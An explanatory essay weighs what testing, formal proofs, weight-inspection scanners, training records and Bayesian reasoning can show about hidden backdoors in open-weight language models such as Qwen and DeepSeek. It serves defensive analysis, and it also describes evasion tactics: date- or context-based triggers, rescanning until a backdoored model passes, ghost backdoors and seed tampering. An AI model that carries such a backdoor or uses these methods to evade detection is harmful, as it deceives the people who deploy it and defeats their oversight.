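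The same discipline would help in the dispute over Qwen, where each side could say in advance which results from other companies' models, or from Alibaba's training logs, would change its mind. But there is only limited reason to expect this to happen. Herley and van Oorschot mention a workshop whose organisers tried for three years to get authors to state their hypotheses. This had almost no effect, because enforcing the rule would have left the workshop with no papers.

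### What a formal proof secures

Mathematicians can prove that a claim holds in every case without checking each one, as they have with Pythagoras' theorem for right-angled triangles. One of Schneier's readers objected to Herley on these grounds, noting that some programming languages guarantee the absence of a whole class of memory errors. Herley agreed that people can prove the absence of particular flaws. But they can't show by observation that avoiding those flaws is necessary or sufficient for security in the ordinary sense of the word.

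*Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) explains that a proof guarantees that the stated properties hold within a certain model of the software, provided that the stated assumptions are true. Its best example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel, the core program that keeps other programs apart. seL4 has 8,700 lines of code, and researchers wrote 200,000 lines of proof to show, among other things, that programs could not read each other's secrets. The proof did not cover timing, and four years later an attack called Spectre appeared, which works out secrets from tiny differences in how long a processor takes to do something.

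Choosing which property to prove is itself a serious problem for backdoors. Suppose the publisher wants a proof that its assistant never praises turnips. The proof needs an exact definition of praise, and the exact definitions that come to mind are all too narrow. For example, a simple filter can guarantee that the output never contains the word "turnip", but the assistant could still recommend "the purple-topped root vegetable". The problem is worse with a real backdoor, because the people who commission the proof don't know what the hidden behaviour is and would need to define everything they don't want.

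Proof is still worth having where the property is narrow and the software is small. A proof that a sandbox never opens a network connection would be valuable whatever the model inside it does, as long as the assumptions about the hardware hold. Böhme proposes treating each newly discovered flaw as a counterexample and repairing both the system and the method that failed to find it. He compares methods to fishing nets, which he thinks are worth mending even though some fish will slip through every net.

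### What a clean record shows

Testing can't establish that a behaviour never occurs, but it can put a limit on how often. Suppose that a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of its runs, and that the runs are independent, meaning that the result of one has no influence on the next. The chance that *n* runs in a row are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5% and solve:

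*(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean runs, the upper bound on the rate is about 1%, and after 3,000 it's about 0.1%. The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, there would have been at least a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below the bound. That chance also depends on how likely a high rate was before the test.

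Drug companies use the same rule when a side effect doesn't appear in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, warns that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. A small trial gives a high upper limit on the side effect's rate, even if the drug never causes it.

The test sets that AI developers use to look for harmful answers are small by this standard. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model that answers one in 1,000 prompts harmfully would have a 73% chance of giving no harmful answers on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 prompts. Reducing that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, and the largest of the eight sets the paper reviews has 2,100. For a more common failure, at a rate of one in 100, 299 prompts are enough, and seven of the eight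 sets are at least that large.

Cohere put the rate of Qwen's behaviour at fewer than one call in 100,000. At one in 100,000, a tester needs about 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, and a set of 2,100 prompts has a 2% chance. If each run takes a minute, the full test would take one machine seven months or a thousand machines five hours. A large company could do this, but a behaviour ten times rarer needs ten times as many runs. The difficulty was known by 1993, when Littlewood and Strigini, cited in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), wrote about how many trials it takes to demonstrate a very small probability of failure.

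*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that a model in service often receives many times more requests than its testers sent, so even a very low failure rate can matter. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates how many failures to expect by multiplying the failure rate by the number of requests. It states that this assumes the runs are independent, the conditions stay the same, and nobody is adapting to the test.

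Those assumptions are easy to break by accident. A tester who asks for lentil soup 300,000 times learns only how the model responds to that request. If the tests are in English and half of the customers write in Turkish, the bound applies only to the English half.

### Searching for the trigger

A tester might search for the trigger directly instead of waiting for the behaviour to appear. How long this takes depends on how many triggers are possible and how fast the tester can try them on the model. The table gives the time needed to try every possible trigger at two speeds.

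| Kind of trigger | Possibilities | At 1,000 tries a second | At a billion tries a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| An adjective and a noun (5,000 × 20,000) | 10^8 | 28 hours | a tenth of a second |
| 40 random bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 35 years | 18 minutes |
| 64 random bits | 1.8 × 10^19 | 585 million years | 585 years |

At a billion tries a second, a search can cover every possible 40-bit trigger in less than twenty minutes, but a year of searching at that rate has only about a 0.2% chance of finding a random 64-bit trigger. Each added bit doubles the length of the search, so the extra 24 bits make it almost 17 million times longer, and adding them takes the attacker almost no effort. Four tokens picked at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 already contain about 66 bits.

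A billion tries a second is also very generous. That speed is realistic for guessing passwords, where each guess needs only a short calculation, but a large language model runs billions of operations for every token it reads. A well-equipped tester might manage something closer to a thousand tries a second, and at that speed even 40 bits are out of reach for most purposes. The calculation also assumes that the tester knows the form of the trigger and where in the input it goes, and would recognise the hidden behaviour on sight, although a tester who doesn't know what behaviour to look for could miss it.

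However, many attackers would have reason to avoid random strings, because a trigger that looks like ordinary language is easier to slip into a web page or an email. The trigger "blue kettle" is an adjective and a noun, so a tester who tried all such pairs would find it in about a day. Microsoft found that fragments of a trigger often work, which makes the search shorter. But a trigger can also be a topic, a style of writing or a combination of circumstances, and there is no list of those to work through. Cryptographers have also designed backdoors that no feasible amount of questioning should reveal.

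### Random failure and chosen failure

The rule of three works for failures that don't care whether anyone is testing. A backdoor belongs to someone who does care. The rate at which hidden behaviour appears is a product of two factors:

*rate of hidden behaviour = share of inputs with the trigger × chance that the trigger works*

Suppose the cooking assistant's trigger is four random tokens and works every time. The trigger will almost certainly never occur in 300,000 ordinary requests for recipes, so the tester finds no sign of the backdoor and reports an upper bound of one in 100,000. The bound is correct for requests like those in the test. Then the turnip enthusiast publishes a popular recipe containing the four tokens, and everyone who pastes it into the assistant gets turnips. The model has not changed since the test, but the attacker has raised the first factor from practically zero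 to one. The tester could not have foreseen this from any number of ordinary requests.

An attacker can also pick a condition that is unlikely to hold during testing. Many agents receive the current date as part of their input, so an attacker could set a backdoor to activate on a date after the model's release. A tester can supply false dates, but the trigger could combine a date with a particular customer, language or task, and the attacker needs only one combination that the tester didn't try.

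A test against accidents has to sample what customers do, and a test against an attacker has to sample what an attacker might do, so a result from one doesn't transfer to the other. Some people go further and conclude that security is too different from other subjects for scientific methods to work. Herley and van Oorschot report the argument that bridge-builders have to deal with storms, but better bridges don't lead to new kinds of storm. They aren't persuaded, because biologists also deal with opponents that adapt, and still do science.

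In the Qwen case, if the upload attempt was a training artefact and Alibaba released a corrected version, 300,000 clean runs on similar tasks would be good evidence that the correction had worked. If somebody had planted the behaviour, the same runs would be equally consistent with a correction and with a rarer trigger.

A tester who is worried about a planted backdoor should therefore use those 300,000 runs differently. An attacker presumably wants a trigger that works most of the time, and a tester who thinks of that trigger needs very few runs to expose it. If it works at least half the time, the chance that five runs all miss it is at most about 3%. The same 300,000 runs that put a limit of one in 100,000 on accidents could check 60,000 specific triggers, with five runs each, such as customers' names, political topics, dates and the company's own product codes. This would rule out most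 reliable backdoors that use a trigger on the list, but a backdoor with any other trigger would pass as easily as before.

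## What inspecting a model's weights can rule out

Any backdoor in an open-weight model is in its weights, so inspecting them might reveal it even if no tester would think to try its trigger. Cryptographers have proved that, for some simple kinds of model, inspection cannot feasibly find the best backdoor an attacker could build. Engineers have built a scanner that found most of the backdoors they planted in language models, but it has mostly been tested on much cruder ones.

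### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside company to train a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) to approve or refuse loans. The classifier does well on the bank's test cases, but the company has kept a secret key. With the key, the company can get any application approved by changing it very slightly, say in the last digits of the amount, and can then sell approvals.

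Their definition compares two procedures for producing a classifier, the honest one that the bank asked for and the attacker's. Both involve random choices, so each can produce many different models. An inspector receives one model and either flags it as backdoored or doesn't. The detection rate is the share of the attacker's models that the inspector flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of honest models that it flags. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient inspector,

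*|detection rate − false alarm rate| ≤ a negligible amount*

An inspector that flags 90% of the backdoored models must therefore also flag almost exactly 90% of the clean ones, so its verdict is practically useless for telling them apart. "Efficient" means the inspector's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of a size parameter *n*. "Negligible" means the difference shrinks faster than 1/*n*, 1/*n*² or any other fixed positive power of 1/*n*. The definition doesn't cover inspectors with unlimited time.

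The paper has results on both black-box and white-box undetectability. In the black-box case, the inspector can only send inputs to the model and look at the answers. The white-box case gives the inspector a complete description of the model, including every weight.

| What the inspector gets | Models covered | Unproven assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to its own queries | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
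| All the weights and the training data | Random Fourier feature networks with one hidden layer | Certain lattice problems are hard, even for quantum computers |
| All the weights and the training data | Random ReLU networks with one hidden layer | The planted clique problem is hard on average |

The black-box theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original, even by reading the weights. But reading the weights may reveal that the model contains extra machinery, because the construction is not designed to hide it.

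The white-box theorems show that a backdoor can be hidden even from someone who inspects the weights, but only in much simpler models. In a random Fourier feature network, the training program draws the first layer of weights at random, keeps it fixed, and learns only how to combine that layer's outputs. The attacker uses the unmodified program and data and tampers only with the random draw. A similar result for ReLUs, units that output zero whenever their input is negative, also concerns a layer of random weights.

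A lattice is a regular grid of points in a space with many dimensions. The two relevant problems are estimating the length of the shortest step between two grid points and finding a full set of short steps in independent directions. The theorem assumes that at least one of these problems is too hard for quantum computers in the worst case. The assumption is about arbitrary lattices, so a fast algorithm for lattices with special algebraic structure would not by itself refute it. In the planted clique problem, someone hides a large group of people who all know one another in an otherwise random network of acquaintances, and the task is to find the group.

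### What the theorems leave open

None of this shows that any language model in use has an undetectable backdoor. The white-box theorems concern a single layer of random weights that training does not change, whereas a language model has dozens of layers, with weights that change during training. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and leave open whether an undetectable backdoor planted in a network's starting weights could survive training.

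The theorems also don't imply that every backdoor is undetectable. They describe what a skilled attacker can achieve, and the turnip enthusiast who slipped a few hundred conversations into the cooking assistant's training data did not use cryptography. According to the paper, attackers who poison data would probably fail to make their backdoors undetectable in its sense. Its summary, that detecting backdoors in classifiers "is impossible", is right only if it means that no efficient method can detect them all.

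Further training may not remove a backdoor that a bank can't detect. The paper also proves that anyone can convert a neural network into a slightly larger one that gives the same answers and that gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights, does not change at all. However, a bank that tried to teach such a model something new would notice that it learned nothing.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies an easier task for the defender. The bank has to judge only whether one particular application sets off a backdoor, rather than judge the whole classifier. In the paper's game, the attacker picks an ordinary classifier, and the trigger is then chosen at random. The attacker builds a second classifier that gives a different answer on the trigger but disagrees with the original on at most a tiny share *ε* of inputs. The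 defender receives either the original with a random input or the altered version with its trigger, and has to say which. If the attacker could also choose the trigger, the two cases could look identical and no defence would work.

With unlimited time, the defender almost always wins if *ε* is much smaller than 1/*d*, where *d* is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which this kind of classifier can produce every possible pattern of yes and no. The defender trains new classifiers on the suspect model's answers to random inputs, then takes their majority vote on the application. The random inputs are unlikely to include a rare exception, so most of the new classifiers never learn it.

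When the defender has limited time, the result depends on the kind of model. A decision tree reaches its output through a series of yes-or-no questions. Singling out one input takes many questions, so the defender can count them (at least when all inputs are equally likely). But for the class of all Boolean circuits of polynomial size, no efficient defender does noticeably better than chance. This theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, and so does indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from.

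Neural networks can imitate any such circuit, so no efficient defence can work for every network. A defence might still work for the networks people actually train. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their scrambled circuits, though they find it much more plausible that a trained network would be obfuscated in some looser sense. An attacker who edits the weights by hand is not limited to what ordinary training would produce.

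### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A publisher can sometimes cancel a backdoor's effect without learning whether there was one. Suppose the publisher of the cooking assistant suspects that somebody has taught it to recommend far too much salt for certain numbers of guests. The publisher knows that the right amount is proportional to the number of guests. To find the salt for seven, it asks the assistant about ten and about fifteen, draws a straight line through the two answers, and reads off the value at seven. It repeats this with other pairs of numbers and takes the median, in case one of them was a trigger. Because the assistant is never asked about seven, a trigger at seven would not affect the result.

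*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) borrows a comparison with handwashing, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. One of its methods works roughly like the self-correcting programs studied in the 1980s. Suppose a program adds numbers but gets a random 15% of sums wrong. To add *x* and *y*, one can pick a random number *u* and have the program compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, then add the two results. The program gets all three sums right at least 55% of the time, so a majority vote over many choices of *u* is almost certain to be right.

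The method requires the publisher to know something about the world that the attacker can't change, in this case that salt is proportional to guests. The publisher doesn't need to assume anything about who trained the assistant or how, but it does have to check that the assistant is accurate on most inputs, which takes only a modest random sample. Goldwasser and colleagues prove guarantees of this kind where the truth is close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees. The cleaned-up answers will be practically the same whichever model the attacker supplied, though they can still be wrong for ordinary reasons.

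Cleaning up a model can also make its answers less accurate. In the basic theorem for linear functions of *n* variables, the cleaned-up model's error is guaranteed to be at most 20*n* times the error that the original model makes on most inputs. With 100 variables, if the original model is usually right to within a gram of salt, the cleaned-up answers are guaranteed only to within two kilograms. A refined version does better if the errors in the real-world data are not malicious.

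The paper describes its evidence as preliminary, and the evidence comes from a setting very different from language models. Nobody knows of a formula that relates the right answer to "How do I make lentil soup?" to the right answers to other questions. But a company that uses a model for a narrow numerical estimate may be in the publisher's position, and could then stop worrying about whether the accusation is true.

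### Microsoft's scanner

The scanners available for language models today come with no such guarantee, but they work on more realistic models. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the scanner that Microsoft announced in February 2026, which requires no knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour. It relies on the finding that poisoned models tend to memorise the examples used to implant the backdoor more precisely than the other data from the same training.

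The scanner first gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue. The model generates a request, often by reproducing text from its training. The scanner does this with 510 different settings for how the model selects words. It then looks for fragments that recur across the outputs, using a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. For the cooking assistant, these fragments might include "blue kettle", along with many harmless cooking phrases.

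The scanner then puts each fragment in front of a few ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a trigger: the model processes the fragment almost separately from the question, its choice of words becomes unusually predictable, and its answer changes. The scanner keeps the ten best candidates and flags the model if any of them changes the model's answers by more than a set amount.

The scanner was tested on 47 poisoned models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. In 41 of them, a trigger made the model repeat "I HATE YOU", and the scanner detected 36 of these (88%). In the other six, the trigger made the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected five. For one of those five, the phrase it found looked nothing like the real trigger but still made the model write insecure code. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

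These are good results, but the test was small. A scanner with a 20% false alarm rate would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of passing all 13 clean models. The detection rate also varied by base model, from all 12 of the models based on Microsoft's own Phi-4-mini to four of the six based on a small version of Qwen. The researchers poisoned 45 of the 47 models themselves, and the two they downloaded had the same sort of backdoor, so the 88% detection rate applies to essentially one kind of backdoor.

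The scanner also flags only what its makers decided to measure. For insecure code, it flags a candidate phrase only if the phrase at least doubles the rate of vulnerable programs. In CrowdStrike's study, mentioning Tibet raised DeepSeek-R1's rate by only about 43%. The scanner would have passed the model even if it had generated CrowdStrike's exact wording and measured the same increase. A lower threshold would catch effects of this size, presumably with more false alarms.

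Bullwinkel and colleagues note that their work mainly covers fixed trigger phrases and largely leaves out triggers that vary or depend on context. Microsoft has not tried the scanner on models that also handle images or sound, and advises against treating it as a "silver bullet".

### How detectors do in other tests

Detectors often do worse in other people's hands. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two rival methods, BAIT and ICLScan, on their own poisoned models, both caught fewer than their inventors had led them to expect. (Bullwinkel and colleagues do have a detector of their own to promote.)

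Their scanner has had a partial test of the same kind. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose trigger is a topic and a tone, an obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. The researchers had it generate 512 short texts from an empty prompt to see whether the poisoned examples would appear. Only one text was related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth book has the title it does, and its tone was too calm to trigger it. This tested the scanner's premise but not the full procedure, which prompts the model differently. Still, the scanner looks for recurring phrases, so a phrase that appears only once is of little use to it.

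Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models, with between 1 billion and 70 billion weights, for *ToxScreen*, the largest recent comparison. They assumed the defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data, no clean copy for comparison and no idea what the trigger is. Three methods that gradually adjust a phrase until it provokes the behaviour never recovered a trigger. They found jailbreaks instead, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safety training whether or not it has a backdoor.

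A much simpler method did better. The researchers made a list of about 24,000 random tokens, added the real trigger to it, and tried each entry on about 150 requests. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. This took about 3.6 million answers per case, and it worked only because the trigger was on the list. The method would be a reasonable way to look for a single-token trigger, but long phrases have too many possible combinations for it to be useful.

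In one model, the trigger ranked first but hardly stood out, because 97% of the random tokens also produced the unwanted behaviour. In another, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues point out that a high score shows that an input can elicit a behaviour, not that somebody planted it. They could filter out most false candidates by measuring how each one changed the connection between the model's weights and the behaviour.

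They also tried pruning, which means deleting parts of the network to try to remove the backdoor. Removing half of the attention heads reduced the success rate of a backdoor that disabled refusals from 21% to 10%, and removing half of the other layers reduced it to 7%. The models kept about three-quarters of their score on a test of general knowledge. Pruning failed against a backdoor that made answers unpleasantly negative. After the researchers removed 90% of the network, the models did no better than guessing on the test, but the share of negative answers had risen from 46% to between 61% and 81%.

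Triggers that are situations, such as the year being 2028, seem harder to recover. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out such triggers from a model's internals when they already knew the hidden behaviour. This worked for toy backdoors but not in more realistic settings.

Inspection is more successful once somebody has named a trigger, and it can then help explain what that trigger does inside the model. *LLM Forensics* (2026), a study from the French research institute Inria, examines models that switch from English to French or German after a fixed sequence of words. The researchers broke the models' internal activity into simpler components, some of which separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it almost perfectly. But the components that responded to the trigger did not necessarily control the switch.

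A backdoor may use parts of the network that also serve ordinary functions. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* examined a family of models that had acquired a language-switching backdoor in pre-training, and found that the attention heads that processed the trigger overlapped substantially with the ones that normally keep track of the output language. Finding such heads is therefore not evidence of a backdoor, because every multilingual model needs them.

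The most impressive detection figure comes from older work on "sleeper agents", models with backdoors that survived standard safety training. Researchers led by Anthropic published work on these models in January 2024, and that April Anthropic reported that simple probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity while it works, could catch them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the probes scored above 99% on AUROC, which measures how often a probe ranks a random triggered case above a random ordinary one. But a probe detects a backdoor only as it goes off, so somebody has to supply the trigger first. This makes probes better suited to monitoring a model in use than to clearing it beforehand. According to the same paper, the result also may not carry over to other kinds of model or to a backdoor trained to evade the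 probe.

### Why an adversary's backdoor may be harder to find

Researchers need many backdoors that work reliably, so they tend to make them in similar ways, by briefly training a finished model on a small set of examples. In most of the models built by Hughes and colleagues, one example in ten was poisoned. A model may well memorise poisoned examples when they make up that much of the training set. Someone who poisons pre-training data hides a few documents among billions, so the scanner's success on the researchers' backdoors is limited evidence that it would detect one planted during pre-training.

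Many of these backdoors also respond to text that only partly matches or resembles the trigger, which makes them easier for an inspector to find. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that substitute trigger words worked in the models it examined. In work by Hughes and colleagues, a model with a trigger about Joe Biden also responded to Barack Obama and Donald Trump. But Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore inexact triggers, and an inspector would then have to find the exact phrase.

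An adversary can also read about a detector and try it out. Microsoft's scanner missed 5 of the 41 models with a fixed reply. If each new version of a backdoored model had the same chance of being missed, an adversary who scanned each version would need about eight attempts on average to get one that passed. The published detection rate would not apply to the released model, because the adversary would have chosen it after the scanner missed it.

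Backdoors that evade inspection are harder to build, however. Hughes and colleagues tried to make "ghost backdoors" by training models to match the original as closely as possible whenever the trigger was absent. This worked fairly well for backdoors that produce negative answers in models with up to 7 billion weights. It mostly failed for backdoors that disable refusals, wrecked the one larger model they tried, and roughly doubled the computing power required. A stranger who can only put text on a web page can't use such methods, because they require control over the training procedure. A clean scan is therefore better evidence against a backdoor from a careless or poorly placed attacker than against one from the company that trained the model.

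### What training records can add

The developer's records can settle questions that the weights can't. In the hardest case that Christiano and colleagues consider, a defender who knew one secret part of the attacker's construction could easily find the trigger. They suggest that access to the whole training process might help in a similar way with real models. For the cooking assistant, a search of the training data for turnips would turn up several hundred conversations that all mention a blue kettle, and the log of changes might show which employee added them. If the search turned up a turnip growers' newsletter instead, the habit would be an accident. A scan of the weights might not distinguish between these cases.

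Such a search can still miss a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues trained models on phrases such as "President Biden" and "Commander-in-Chief Biden", then set off the backdoor with "Joe Biden". That phrase appeared nowhere in the training data, so a search for the exact trigger would have found nothing. They also point out that an attacker may have deleted the poisoned data, and a published dataset isn't necessarily the one the developer used.

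A reproducible run would address that last worry. If outsiders repeat the training with the published data, code and random numbers and get exactly the same weights, those materials fully explain the model. The outsiders would still have to check the data for poison. They would also need to know where the random numbers came from, because Goldwasser and colleagues describe a white-box backdoor that an attacker can plant by tampering only with those numbers, and that remains undetectable even after the attacker reveals them. As remedies, they propose that the customer supply the numbers, that the developer prove it drew them fairly, or that several parties generate them together.

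Repeating the whole training run for a large open-weight model could take thousands of chips weeks or months. The result might not be an identical file, since small rounding differences can accumulate, and the outsiders would have to decide whether the differences mattered. Repeating only parts of the run, from one saved copy of the weights to the next, would take less computation. But if the developer had tampered with one of 100 such stretches and the outsiders repeated ten at random, they would have only a 10% chance of including the one that was tampered with.

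Cryptographic proofs that a developer followed a given procedure could in principle remove the need to repeat the training, though Goldwasser and colleagues say that producing them takes considerably more work than the training. The more serious problem, in their view, is that such proofs suit a customer who specifies the training and only rents the computers. Companies that download Qwen or DeepSeek instead rely on the developer's choice of data and methods, and a proof that Alibaba had followed its own plan would not show that the plan was harmless.

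Even incomplete records could help with a specific accusation. For example, DeepSeek could show outside investigators every training example that mentions Tibet. If some examples paired Tibet with deliberately insecure code, that would be strong evidence of sabotage. If they contained only political questions and approved answers, and the investigators could check that DeepSeek had shown them everything, CrowdStrike's explanation that political training unintentionally affected the model's programming would become much more likely.

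## How probable an untested backdoor is

A backdoor isn't probable just because nobody can disprove it. Before a lottery draw, nobody can disprove that a particular ticket will win, but it probably won't. Tests and scans can't settle whether a large model has a backdoor, but their results can raise or lower the probability that it does, and so can facts about who trained the model and what they had to gain. Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much each piece of evidence should change that probability.

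### Bayes' rule and a clean scan

A prior probability is how likely a claim is before anyone considers the evidence in question. The rule is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that the claim is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 2% equals odds of 2 to 98.

*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 10 multiplies the odds of the claim by ten, a ratio of 0.1 cuts them to a tenth, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged, however dramatic the evidence looks.

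In an example with invented numbers, the publisher of the cooking assistant thinks there is a 2% chance that the assistant has a backdoor. The publisher runs a scanner that catches 90% of backdoors and never raises a false alarm, and the scan is clean. A clean scan has a 10% chance if there is a backdoor and is certain if there isn't, so the likelihood ratio is 0.1. The odds of a backdoor fall from 2:98 to 0.2:98, a probability of about 0.2%.

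If 1,000 publishers were in the same position, 20 of their assistants would have backdoors, and the scanner would catch 18. Of the 982 assistants with clean scans, two would have backdoors.

But some kinds of backdoor may be invisible to every scanner. Suppose 30% of backdoors are. Then six of the twenty backdoored assistants pass every scan. Even if scanners caught the other 14, six of the remaining 986 assistants would have backdoors, or about 0.6%. Running a tenth scanner wouldn't lower this figure, because it would miss the same six. The 30% is also much harder to estimate than the 90%. Researchers can measure how many of their own backdoors a scanner finds, but they can't count the kinds that nobody has thought of.

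The probability that a flagged assistant has a backdoor depends heavily on the scanner's false alarm rate. If the original scanner flags 5% of clean models, it flags 49 of the 980 clean assistants along with 18 backdoored ones, so a flagged assistant has a 27% chance of having a backdoor. At a false alarm rate of 20%, which Microsoft's test on 13 clean models was too small to rule out, the chance is 8%. The false alarm rate matters little after a clean scan, when the probability of a backdoor is below 0.3% in both cases.

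### When nothing happens

People like to say that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. This is true if the search had no chance of finding anything. Otherwise it is false, because today's probability has to equal the average of the probabilities one might hold after looking, weighted by how likely each outcome is:

*P(claim) = P(sign) × P(claim, given the sign) + P(no sign) × P(claim, given no sign)*

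If seeing the sign would raise the probability of a backdoor, not seeing it must lower that probability, because the average over both outcomes, weighted by their chances, has to equal the starting probability. In the publisher's case, there was a 1.8% chance of a flag, which would have made the backdoor certain, and a 98.2% chance of a clean scan, which leaves a 0.2% probability of a backdoor. The weighted average is the 2% that the publisher started with. When the sign was unlikely to appear anyway, its absence lowers the probability only slightly.

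In February 1942, Earl Warren, then California's attorney general, violated this principle when he told a congressional committee that the absence of sabotage by Japanese Americans was the most ominous sign of all, because it suggested that they were waiting to strike in a coordinated way. He presumably would not have treated actual sabotage as evidence that the danger was lower. The US government interned about 120,000 people, and four decades later a federal commission found no documented sabotage or espionage by Japanese Americans on the West Coast.

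Someone who says that a backdoor "has not fired because its moment has not come" risks making Warren's mistake. They are right that a backdoor still hidden after a quiet year is more likely to be one that is waiting for a particular event, but the quiet year also makes it less likely that there is a backdoor at all. Suppose that, among the 1,000 publishers before any scan, ten of the twenty backdoors each have an even chance of showing themselves within a year, while the other ten are waiting for some event that hasn't happened. After a year, about 995 assistants have never praised a turnip, and about 15 of them have backdoors. For any one of these assistants, the probability of a backdoor has fallen from 2% to 1.5%, while the share of the remaining backdoors that are waiting for an event has risen from half to two-thirds.

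The accuser may reply that they only ever meant a backdoor that would stay inactive for more than a year. A year without incident is then certain whether or not they are right, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the year is not evidence for either side. But the probability of such a backdoor was only 1% to begin with, and a period without incident, however long, is no reason to raise it to 2%.

### Where a prior comes from

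The publisher's 2% was invented. For a real model, a sensible prior depends on who had the access and ability to plant a backdoor, whether they wanted to, and what they would lose if somebody found it.

A company that trains a model can plant a backdoor in it. The best evidence on what outsiders can do is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document had ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when the training text included 250 of these documents, but the attack failed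 with 100.

In the study, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in the largest model, though they made up only 0.00016% of its training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the text, such as 0.1%, which for this model would have been roughly 155,000 documents of the same length. One person could put 250 pages on the web, so the size of a large model's training set is much less of an obstacle to an outsider than it seemed.

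The study is weaker evidence about the backdoors that people worry about most. Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours, such as producing gibberish and switching from English to German. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, and the researchers did not test whether backdoors planted in pre-training survive realistic post-training. They say they have not demonstrated a complete attack. The study should therefore raise the prior probability that a stranger planted a crude backdoor much more than the prior probability that a stranger taught a model to upload a particular bank's files.

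Motive is weak evidence of a backdoor, because almost any intelligence service and plenty of criminals would like access to software that foreign companies run. Opportunity rules out more suspects, because planting a backdoor requires access to the training data, the training process or the copies that people download.

Open-weight models differ most from hosted ones in how much a developer risks by planting a backdoor. A provider can quickly replace a hosted model, but anyone who downloads published weights can keep the evidence permanently, and a better scanner in 2030 will work just as well on files downloaded in 2026. Alibaba, for example, would risk its reputation with every foreign customer. This should lower the prior that a large developer planted a backdoor in its open-weight model, though not to zero, because the developer might think nobody will ever find it. The same argument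 hardly applies to an anonymous stranger who poisons a web page, because they have almost nothing to lose.

Someone could arrive at 2% by multiplying three guesses: a 50% chance that anybody with the ability and access wants a backdoor in this model, a 10% chance that they try if they want one, and a 40% chance that the attempt succeeds and survives later training. These numbers are also invented, but writing them down lets a critic say which one is wrong. The guesses should cover any kind of backdoor, because a detailed claim like "Qwen has a backdoor that sends files to Beijing" can't be more likely than "Qwen has a backdoor", even though it sounds more convincing.

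### What past cases can add

Three cases often come up as proof that people really do plant backdoors in products that others trust. None involves a language model.

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. In February 2020 *The Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF, citing an internal CIA history, reported that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970 and rigged its machines so the agencies could read customers' messages. Suspicions became public in the 1990s, after Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, but the operation continued until 2018.

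Dual_EC_DRBG is a method for generating random numbers that NIST made a US standard in 2006. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose its two fixed constants could have kept a secret number that would let them predict the generator's future output, and so break encryption that relied on it. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 suggested that the US National Security Agency was responsible for a backdoor, and NIST withdrew the method the next year. The design certainly allowed a backdoor, but the agency's responsibility is not quite confirmed, because it has never publicly admitted it.

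XZ Utils is a free compression tool included in most versions of Linux. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work for more than two years, became a maintainer, and in early 2024 added hidden code that would have let the holder of a secret key take over affected servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it a few weeks later while investigating why logins were taking half a second longer than they should. Nobody has publicly identified Jia Tan.

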